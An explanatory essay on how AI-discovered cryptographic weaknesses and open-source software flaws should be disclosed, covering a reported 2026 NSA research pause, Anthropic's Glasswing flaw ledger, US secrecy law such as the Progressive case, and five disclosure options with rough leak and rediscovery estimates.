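Privacy law covers an AI's conclusion when it is about an identifiable person. A weakness in an encryption method isn't about anyone, but releasing it could expose the messages of everyone who uses the method. Unlike the navy's tug booking, the published mathematics from which a model derives such a weakness can't be restricted. In the United States, the company that runs the model mostly decides what happens to the finding, because the government's secrecy powers rarely cover such findings. Neither the company nor the government can stop another model from reaching the same conclusion.

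### The cryptography findings of 2026

Cryptography keeps data private and proves who sent a message. Designers publish their algorithms so that other people can try to break them, which means a model looking for weaknesses can work entirely from public papers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. Neither attack affected any system in production, and Anthropic published both.

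Later findings did affect systems in use. In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. The companies said they had both promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

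The companies did not mention a pause in research, but several news reports did. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work at the request of the National Security Agency, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic had reportedly been waiting since October, and Google's research had reportedly stopped in November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported the request but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. In their statement, the two companies defended testing models for cryptographic ability before release. This doesn't establish whether they paused research, since a company could keep testing new models while halting a wider research programme.

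Reuters reported that the NSA was considering further restrictions. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

Everyone else has learned very little about the weaknesses. On 2 December, the NSA (2026) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. It told them that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the agency did not specify which systems. Operators can still follow the advice, because they can replace an algorithm without understanding its weakness.

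Even from a warning this vague, a rival learns that such weaknesses exist and that current models can find them, which makes the search easier to justify. The companies also named some kinds of cryptography that the findings don't affect, so a rival knows where not to look. Reuters reported that the warning also immediately triggered a dramatic fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. Silence would have avoided all this, but operators would then have had less reason to hurry.

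### Slowing disclosure or slowing research

Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully, especially when people need time to assess and repair the damage. But she opposed slowing the research itself. Cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving serious attempts to break them, so fewer attempts would leave people less sure which systems are safe. She also thought nobody could assume that mathematical discoveries would stay within one country or a few laboratories.

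Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography. But Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, reached a similar conclusion. He told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disagreed, saying on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

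The best argument for a pause is that nobody can steal a discovery before someone makes it. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Goldwasser's point about containment doesn't fully answer this concern. An adversary might eventually find the same weakness on its own, but stealing the work could let it learn of the weakness years earlier.

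How much a pause helps depends on how soon the adversary would reach the same conclusion alone. A pause makes sense if that would take years, because theft is then the main danger, but if it would take weeks, a pause mostly delays the defenders. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Two months is about two-thirds of that lead, but the pause has probably used up less of it, because the 90 days describe general ability and a pause in one field doesn't slow a lab's other work. An adversary with an equally good model would also have to apply it to the right problem and pay for the computing.

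Some cryptographers thought in the summer that AI had arrived at a good time. Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University argued in July that because the world was already replacing its older public-key algorithms, a burst of public attacks could expose bad replacements before anyone relied on them (quoted in Willison, 2026). This argument strongly supports publishing attacks on proposed algorithms, but it is weaker for the findings announced in December, which concern systems that people already use and may need years to replace.

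Secrecy also makes a finding harder to check. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Matthew Green pointed out that an attack that runs in a few hours is easy to verify because anyone can run the code. Subtler results may need a formal proof, and experts often still have to check that the proof states the right theorem. If only one lab and one agency see such a result, few people can catch a mistake, and organisations could spend a lot of money responding to a false result.

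In November, Anthropic took a middle course with separate research on a family of post-quantum algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the company showed its results to a group of outside cryptographers and to the government before publishing them. By the company's account, the results had no practical consequences for current systems, so there was little risk in either publishing them or delaying them a few weeks.

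### A list of unfixed flaws

Software flaws raise the same problem thousands of times over. Anyone can read the code of open-source programs, which run much of the internet. A model can search that code and list flaws that nobody has fixed. Each entry is a conclusion drawn from public information, and it could show an attacker a way in.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to find such flaws, and the company reports them to maintainers, the people who look after each program. A public ledger tracks the results. In a critical review published in November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. That is a fix rate of about 4%. The true rate may be higher if maintainers have made fixes that the ledger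 doesn't yet list, or if some of the reports are duplicates or mistakes.

Anthropic needs a list of the software flaws it has found so that it can tell maintainers about them and check whether they have fixed them. Refusing to make the list wouldn't remove any flaws, and attackers can scan the same public code. Publishing a count also lets outsiders see how slowly repairs are going. But the reports behind the count are an especially dangerous compilation, because a thief would get thousands of leads at once without paying for the search or sorting out the false alarms. Holding the list also lets one company decide whose software to examine first and who hears about a flaw first.

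Whether the list is worth keeping depends on how many flaws maintainers fix. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each month of finding any given flaw themselves. Fixing 217 of the 5,083 flaws would then prevent about 25 discoveries over the next year. A 0.5% chance that someone steals the other 4,866 reports that year would expose about 24 flaws on average, which nearly cancels the benefit. If maintainers fixed half of the 5,083 instead, they would prevent about 289 discoveries, and the list would be worth keeping unless the yearly chance of theft was above about 11%. These rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out the benefit of fixes after the first year. Still, finding more flaws than maintainers can fix makes the list more valuable to a thief without making anyone safer.

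Anthropic or any other holder of such a list could reveal less by publishing only a hash of each report. When it later released the report, anyone could confirm that it had made the discovery on the date it claimed. Naming the affected program beside the hash would remove some of the protection, because an attacker could then run a model on that program alone. The repair can also reveal the flaw, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what the maintainer fixed, and attack everyone who hasn't yet updated.

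### What the government can order

If a company uses its own model and public papers to find a weakness, the finding falls outside the classification order because the government doesn't own, produce or control it. The NSA could classify its own analysis of the weakness, or work that a company did for the agency under contract, but the original finding would still belong to the company that made it.

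Requiring clearances might give the government more control, because people with clearances sign secrecy agreements. But the court in *Marchetti* enforced such an agreement only for classified information, so the NSA would still need a legal basis for classifying what a private lab had discovered. The proposal also worries people abroad. One of Reuters' sources said that the government could classify some non-American cryptographers' work and then forbid them to read it.

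Nuclear weapons are the exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons are "Restricted Data" as soon as anyone produces the data, unless the government has declassified them. This applies no matter who owns the data, and no official has to classify them first. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Read literally, the act would cover a weapon design that an AI model worked out from physics textbooks.

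In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had written it using public sources and interviews. The government argued that even if the separate pieces of information were public, Morland's combined explanation was not.

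Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction in March 1979. He feared the article could help a medium-sized country develop a bomb faster, though he didn't think it would let anyone build one at home. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would take away some of its freedom to publish, while wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought his case was different partly because Congress had specifically authorised injunctions to protect nuclear data.

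The injunction lasted about six months. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a computer programmer named Charles Hansen wrote a senator a long letter containing much of the same information, and a newspaper in Madison printed it in September. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. No appeals court decided whether Congress can make a private person's conclusions secret from the moment they are reached. The lawsuit also drew attention to the subject and suggested that Morland was close to the truth, much as the NSA's warning confirmed that there was something to find.

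No comparable statute covers cryptography. The nearest is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency believes disclosure would harm national security. The order can apply even if the government has no stake in the invention. It lasts up to a year, the office can renew it, and the inventor can ask for compensation. In 1978, the office imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied to patent a cipher device, but lifted it within months after protests. The office can issue these orders only when somebody applies for a patent. A lab that has found a weakness in an algorithm has little reason to apply, and American law doesn't allow patents on abstract mathematics.

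In the 1990s the US government restricted the use and export of many encryption programs, but the effort eventually failed. Reuters judged that requiring a clearance for AI code-breaking would be the strictest American restriction on cryptographic technology since then.

### Five options when someone else may find it

Keeping a finding secret works best when defenders can finish their repairs before another model makes the same discovery. A maintainer can often repair a software flaw in days, though users may take months to install the update. Replacing an encryption method takes far longer. OpenAI and Anthropic planned to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027. According to Matishak and Martin, a June 2026 executive order gave federal agencies until 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of cryptography, to move their most important systems, and until 2035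 to finish. The NSA warned that the algorithms built into some devices may be impossible to update.

If the American labs made their discoveries around October, a Chinese lab with models an estimated 90 days behind could be capable of making them by January. The American labs have kept the real dates secret, and capability doesn't guarantee success, but secrecy is very unlikely to last until everyone has replaced their systems. At best, it could protect the most important systems while their owners replace them first. The owners of ordinary software are under similar pressure. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

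The main options hold up differently if a second model makes the discovery.

| Option | Main advantage | If another model finds the same thing |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary restriction | A company can start the same day, without a new law | Defenders outside the company may be unprepared |
| Timed disclosure | Those who can fix the problem have a deadline | They are exposed until they finish, but have already started |
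| Sharing with a few defenders | Experts can check the finding and begin repairs | The chosen few are ready, and everyone else is not |
| Government control | One rule covers every lab in the country | A domestic lab must keep quiet, but a foreign one need not |
| Publication | Everyone can check the finding and defend themselves | The second discovery adds little, since attackers already had the first |

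A company that voluntarily restricts its model can at least stop its own customers from repeating the discovery. When OpenAI announced its Astra model in September, it said that only trusted testers would initially get the strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such a limit doesn't apply to other companies' customers or to anyone who downloads an equally capable open model.

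Timed disclosure suits software flaws better than weaknesses in encryption. Security researchers commonly give maintainers about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Applying that deadline to all 4,866 outstanding Glasswing reports at once would require 54 fixes a day, so Anthropic would have to stagger the deadlines or help write the fixes. Once users have installed a fix, though, publishing the flaw does little harm. But publishing a weakness in encryption could expose messages copied earlier, even after everyone has switched to a new algorithm. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later.

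Sharing the details works best when a few people can fix the problem for everyone, as a program's maintainers usually can. Each additional person told makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent 1% chance of revealing the finding, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten people and 87% with 200. An encryption method may have millions of users who each need to replace it. That is too many people to trust with the details, so it makes sense to tell them only to switch to another method.

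Government control lets one body compare what several labs have found. VandeHei described the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most advanced models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis, and he thought its response to the findings was smart. But he compared its little-known scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". The agency breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could be tempted to keep a weakness secret for its own use. A rule that gives it the first look should also set a deadline for warning the people at risk.

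A lab could partly test how likely rediscovery is by running a version of the uplift test on its own computers. It would give a freely available model the published papers and ask it to look for weaknesses, without hinting where they are. If the model succeeds, an adversary can probably do the same. Failure is less informative, because a model with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt would fail 100 times in a row about 74% of the time, yet an adversary who made 1,000 attempts with it would have about a 95% chance of finding the weakness.

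Even a successful test wouldn't always justify publication. A weakness known to one foreign intelligence service is dangerous, but publishing the details would also give them to thousands of criminals who might never have looked for it. For an encryption method still in wide use, it would be better to tell more defenders and bring forward the deadline for replacing it. For a software flaw with a repair ready, the lab and the maintainer should release the repair immediately and publish the details once most users have had time to install it.
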